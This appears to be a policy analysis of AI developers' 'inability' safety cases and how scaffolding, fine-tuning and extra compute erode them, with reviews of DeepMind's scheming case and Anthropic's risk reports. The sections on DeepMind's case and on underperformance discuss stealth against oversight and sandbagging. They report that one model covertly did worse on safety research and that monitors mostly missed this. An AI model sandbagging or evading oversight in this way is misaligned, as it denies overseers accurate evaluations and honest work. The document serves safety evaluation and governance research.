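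METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It found no significant difference in the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, to 32 million, hardly changed the result either. Companies design these products for people who check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's agents worked alone, so the products may help more in ordinary use. Still, METR's simpler tests were not badly misleading, despite years of commercial work on scaffolding.

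A developer therefore can't apply one allowance for extra computation to every model and harm. It can raise the computation budget until scores stop rising, as AISI recommends, and report the whole curve. A curve that levels off is good evidence of what that model can do in that scaffold. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and falling prices will let more people exceed that budget.

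### Testing the sample buffer

These experiments lasted days or weeks, relied mostly on benchmark exercises, and could test only existing techniques. Released models remain in use for much longer. A year after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, people were still downloading it over 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the Singapore Consensus, how to rigorously estimate the worst that people could do with such a model is an open question. Any allowance for improvement over a whole deployment window has to extrapolate from short experiments, as the buffer that Buhl and colleagues sketched attempts to do.

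METR's 2024 experiment gives a rough idea of how much a year of scaffolding and prompting adds. Its four scaffolds represented about a year of METR's own progress and together added 8 points. The experiment covers only one organisation's work on one model, and the uncertainty is nearly as large as the gain.

The second part, on further training, will miss most of the enhancements that matter if its 10% figure is a limit on computation. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, so the limit would be 210,000 hours. That would cost roughly $945,000 at the price Wei and colleagues paid, about $4.50 an hour, and the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could just afford to exceed the limit. But the typical fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, which here would be under 21,000 hours and cost less than $95,000. An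 attacker could use such methods repeatedly without triggering a new safety case.

The amount of compute used is also a poor measure of how much the extra training improves a model. Adding 10% more of the original kind of training gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.1. Minerva's extra training on scientific papers also added about 10%, but its gain in mathematics was above 67. One could instead read the second part as an allowance for improved capability, however much compute the training uses. The developer would then have to say how much improvement it expects and on which test, because the improvement depends so heavily on the training data.

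Neither part, as worded, covers extra inference compute. A user can raise the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens without writing a new prompt, building a new scaffold or training anything, although some scaffolds make the larger budget more useful. By AISI's estimate, this alone could increase the length of cyber tasks a model can complete from 2 hours to 14, and the safety case would formally remain in force. A better trigger would be a score on a named test, measured with a stated token budget that the developer raises as prices fall. The developer would then need a new safety case whenever the model exceeded that score, regardless of which enhancement produced the gain.

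## What published safety cases, their reviewers and company rules show

Google DeepMind has published one of the most explicit inability arguments for a frontier model, and outside reviewers have examined it in detail. Anthropic also relies partly on inability in its risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. These arguments and reviews show how developers handle later enhancement of real models.

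### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The safety case concerns severe damage from scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

They argue that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause such harm. Stealth here means getting around human oversight as well as the most skilled people could. Situational awareness means a working knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it operates in. They use proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacks these abilities, and the argument succeeds if Gemini lacks either one.

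This structure gives some protection against later enhancement, since someone would have to supply both missing abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that new scaffolding has a 20% chance of supplying each ability within a year. The chance of it supplying both is 4% if the two are independent, but close to 20% if the same long-term memory system would supply both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The reviewers credit DeepMind with a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good. They also praise the company for designing thoughtful tests, releasing them publicly, and listing some of the objections to its own argument.

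The reviewers were much less convinced by the evidence. They judged that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment, which is the claim the argument needs. They gave these judgements in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. This took no stealth, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers' other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million through bad code in 2012, less than the $1 billion the reviewers set as the financial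 threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike example is enough to make the point. If a model with the right access can do severe damage without exceptional stealth, the capability threshold is lower than DeepMind assumed and the margin of safety is smaller.

### What the case covers, and for how long

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind was claiming that the model alone was safe, or the model with its scaffolding, memory and tools. DeepMind did not explain what would happen to the claim if the scaffolding changed, and left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these details, nobody can say whether the safety case covers a new agent built by a Google engineer.

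DeepMind expected the safety case to hold in the near future and extended it to "immediate successors" within four months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic similarly argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

DeepMind supports such extensions with alert thresholds, which it sets below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. This safety margin is designed for new models. A new model usually improves on its predecessor by more than new scaffolding would, so a margin wide enough for the next model should usually cover a few months of enhancements to the current one.

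Testing the successor can also help after that. If a stronger model stays below the threshold with the latest scaffolding, its predecessor probably would too, unless someone has fine-tuned the older model for the task. But once a successor crosses the threshold, DeepMind would have to retest the older model to know whether it was still safe.

The reviewers object that the four-month limit is informal and that DeepMind names no measurable result that would end the safety case early. They think this matters especially because DeepMind is working to build the abilities in question. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want. In an internal deployment, the developer's own staff are the people most likely to enhance the model. DeepMind should at least have said which of its own improvements to the model would require a new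 safety case.

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. They applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, and they attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had reviewed the case, tried to adapt it for a fictional robot manufacturer that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. They saw strong reasons to drop the inability branch and rely on controls. One is that DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model. They also list a serious, unresolved objection that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give an agent stealth abilities that the tested model lacked.

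Their replacement claim lasts three months and applies to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but cannot add it to the product until the agent has been retested. This rule is much better than an expiry date alone, and the manufacturer can enforce it because the manufacturer runs the agent. The token budget should be added to the list of conditions.

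### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic combines inability with other arguments. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that dangerous misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

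METR's best guess was that Anthropic's "low" risk rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

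If METR is right, Anthropic's argument depends mostly on its claim about inability, though it appears to have several independent supports. The risk could then rise even if the models behaved no worse. A more capable model, or better scaffolding for an existing one, would weaken the inability claim and leave Anthropic relying on the arguments that METR found less convincing. Anthropic might not notice the higher risk straight away, because the existing methods might not detect it.

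Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The ai.rud.is commentary mentions that Anthropic had recently disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter), and that the gap was relevant to its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Developers should therefore test their safeguards thoroughly while a model is still too weak to do much harm, because they will depend on those safeguards once it is more capable.

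Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research show a shrinking safety margin. Its February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from this source as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

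An early warning threshold gives a developer time to act only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it, which was becoming difficult. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. A saturated test is also no use for detecting later enhancement, because a model near the maximum has little room to improve its score even if new scaffolding makes it far more capable.

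### When a model does less than it can

All these arguments assume that a model tries its best in tests rather than sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of the time, but DeepMind's reviewers criticised DeepMind for offering no proof that Gemini had not sandbagged. Among other abilities, DeepMind was testing for situational awareness, and a model would need some of it to recognise a test and hold back. A low score on that ability could therefore mean either that the model lacks situational awareness or that it has enough to hide it.

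OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra held back in ordinary work, doing worse on some safety research without saying so (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, 2026). OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

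This drop of more than a third was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It had grown during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

OpenAI's result with GPT-6 Astra shows that the description of a task can lower a model's score without any visible refusal. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have to give models tasks that could well raise ethical doubts, so they can no longer assume that a current model will either try its best or openly refuse. Because OpenAI was not testing for dangerous capabilities, the result does not show that GPT-6 Astra hid any or wanted to appear weak.

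Evaluators can check whether a model has an ability its test results don't show by giving it the same task under several descriptions, as OpenAI did, and by fine-tuning it to attempt the task. OpenAI trained refusals out of gpt-oss before its worst-case tests. If evaluators skip these checks, a user who later describes the task differently might get much better results, which would look like enhancement even though the model had the ability all along.

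### Company rules and the law

Whether developers repeat their tests after release depends largely on their own rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Three of the criteria correspond closely to the terms of the retesting condition, *M*<sub>latest</sub> + *G*(*a*, *d* + *r*) < *C*:

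| What the policy should cover | Term | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough elicitation | *M* | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Regular retesting | *d* | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Effects of post-training enhancements | *G* | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

The companies score lowest on enhancements, where even the best get only half marks. Anthropic considers widely accessible enhancements when it judges what a model can do. This improves the measurement of *M* but leaves out methods that people keep private. Microsoft promises to retest models at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and tools have improved them, which limits *d*. As Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither policy includes an estimate of how much a model could gain between tests.

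A retest also has to lead to action, and any delay in deciding what to do lengthens *r*. OpenAI committed to halting development if a model reached its highest capability level, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. Google DeepMind said it might update its safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release made this necessary, but did not promise to stress-test the safeguards regularly.

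Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for tracking factors outside the model, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. Changes in these factors can lower *C* or raise *G* while the model stays the same.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Companies also revise their policies, and by August 2026 Anthropic had updated its capability thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can immediately change the margin of safety, so a developer that does so should check its earlier inability findings against the new threshold.

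Companies' promises matter more now that laws refer to them. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. It also requires them to allow a safety margin and keep assessments up to date, much like two of the remedies that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The AI Office would need to see the developer's estimate of later capability gains, on the same scale as the margin, to judge whether the margin is wide enough.

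California's SB-53 law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. But a company that never promised to retest its released models does not violate its framework by failing to do so. Proving that a company broke a vague promise is also hard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence than audit the existing claims.

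### How the argument has ended in practice

The inability argument in cybersecurity stopped holding for the leading models with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Its measured ability was already too high for an inability argument, whatever allowance Anthropic made for later gains. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from an inability argument to a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to do.

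The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. A jump of this size could make a forecast like DeepMind's wrong, since it assumed that models developed over the next four months would stay below the dangerous level. Forecasters of gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning should allow for errors at least as large, because they have a shorter record of past gains.

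The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November, so it can no longer restrict the model as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

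Filtering the data may have made the release safer, but a model that scores 81% is still capable of hacking. The 90.5% score roughly indicates what an outsider could achieve by fine-tuning the model on the removed data. Better scaffolding and more inference compute could raise the score further.
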